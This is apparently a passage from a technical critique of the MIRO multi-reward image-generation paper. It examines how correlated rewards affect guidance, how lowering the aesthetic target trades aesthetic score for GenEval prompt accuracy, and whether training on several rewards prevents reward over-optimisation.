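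The theorem allows for such correlations. Dufour and colleagues also consider the simpler case in which the scores are independent given the noisy image, so the joint log-odds are the sum of the seven separate log-odds. They conclude that guidance strongly favours images that do well on every reward over images that excel on one and do poorly on others.

That doesn't follow from a sum. Suppose one image has log-odds of 10 and 0 on two rewards, and another has 4 and 4. The totals are 10 and 8, so the odds favour the lopsided image by a factor of exp(2ω). Like a weighted sum of returns, this tilt ranks Wait above Creep.

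The appendix calculates how far the joint log-odds differ from the sum when rewards are correlated. Under its model of the correlations, the difference is zero if the high and low targets are equally far from the middle of the distribution. The appendix therefore concludes that correlations have little effect on MIRO.

But guidance depends on how the odds change as the image changes, and correlations affect this even when the difference is zero. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of ρ, and a change to the image raises both expected scores equally, the joint log-odds rise by 1/(1 + ρ) times as much as the sum of the separate log-odds. This factor is two-thirds when ρ is 0.5, and it approaches one half as ρ approaches 1, because two identical rewards should count only once.

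The targets also needn't be equally far from the scores expected for a particular noisy image, because they are percentiles of the whole data set. Suppose the high target is 0.5 standard deviations above its expected score and the low target is 2 standard deviations below its own. If the correlation is 0.5, then by the appendix's formula the joint likelihood is 29% of what the sum implies.

MIRO's network can learn these correlations because it receives all seven targets together. Adding up guidance from seven separate models would count overlapping rewards several times. The appendix also gives a formula for the effective number of independent rewards. Under this formula, seven rewards with pairwise correlations of 0.5 would count as 2.8.

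### Lowering only the aesthetic target

GenEval tests whether an image has the objects, colours, numbers and positions named in the prompt. The next table compares it with the aesthetic score, which is one of MIRO's seven training rewards; GenEval is not. "Mixed" means half the training captions came from a language model.

| Model and setting | Captions | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
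| No reward input | Real | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic reward only | Real | 33 | 6.65 |
| MIRO | Real | 57 | 6.28 |
| MIRO trained without the aesthetic reward | Real | 63 | 5.05 |
| No reward input | Mixed | 57 | 4.96 |
| MIRO, all targets at 1 | Mixed | 68 | 6.28 |
| MIRO, aesthetic target at 0.625 | Mixed | 75 | 5.24 |

Lowering only the aesthetic target from 1 to 0.625 raised the GenEval score from 68 to 75 and reduced the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. The score for placing objects correctly rose the most, from 46 to 58. ImageReward, a training reward based on human preferences, also rose from 1.11 to 1.18, although its target stayed at 1. Two other preference scores did not change at the reported precision.

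Changing the target for one reward also changed other scores, and whether they rose or fell depended on the target's value. As Dufour and colleagues raised the aesthetic target from its lowest value to 1, the aesthetic score climbed steadily from 3.7 to 6.3. GenEval peaked at a target of 0.625 and then declined. OpenAI's CLIP score, another measure of prompt matching that wasn't a training reward, peaked at a target of 0.375.

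By default, the model is asked for the highest score on all seven rewards. This may be like asking for (10, 10) at the junction, because few training images are likely to have all seven top scores. Lowering one target can make the combination easier to achieve. But Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval result, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on other prompts.

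### Whether more rewards prevent reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws while the quality it should measure gets worse. Dufour and colleagues argue that conditioning on several rewards naturally prevents reward hacking, because the model has to balance them.

The model trained on aesthetics alone gives the strongest evidence of a trade-off. It had the highest aesthetic score of the single-reward models, but its GenEval score was only 33, compared with 52 for a model without any reward input. Adding the other six rewards limited this damage. MIRO, trained with all seven rewards on the same real captions, scored 57 and kept most of the aesthetic gain.

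Training MIRO without the aesthetic reward raised GenEval from 57 to 63, so that reward still reduced prompt matching when the other six were present. The gain from lowering the aesthetic target in the mixed-caption model also suggests a conflict. Both results are easier to explain if the rewards conflict than if each prevents the model from over-optimizing the others.

The outcome also depends on which rewards the developer chooses. The six models trained on a single reward other than aesthetics each scored between 56 and 58 on GenEval, about the same as MIRO. When Dufour and colleagues removed ImageReward from the seven rewards, the score fell to 51, slightly below the model trained without rewards. Each result is a single score with no reported spread, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

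Even after a generator has trained on all seven rewards, selecting among its finished images by only one can bring back the trade-off between objectives. Generating 128 images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest aesthetic score raised the average aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.81 but lowered GenEval from 68 to 63. Selecting by ImageReward instead raised GenEval to 75 and left the aesthetic score at 6.28.
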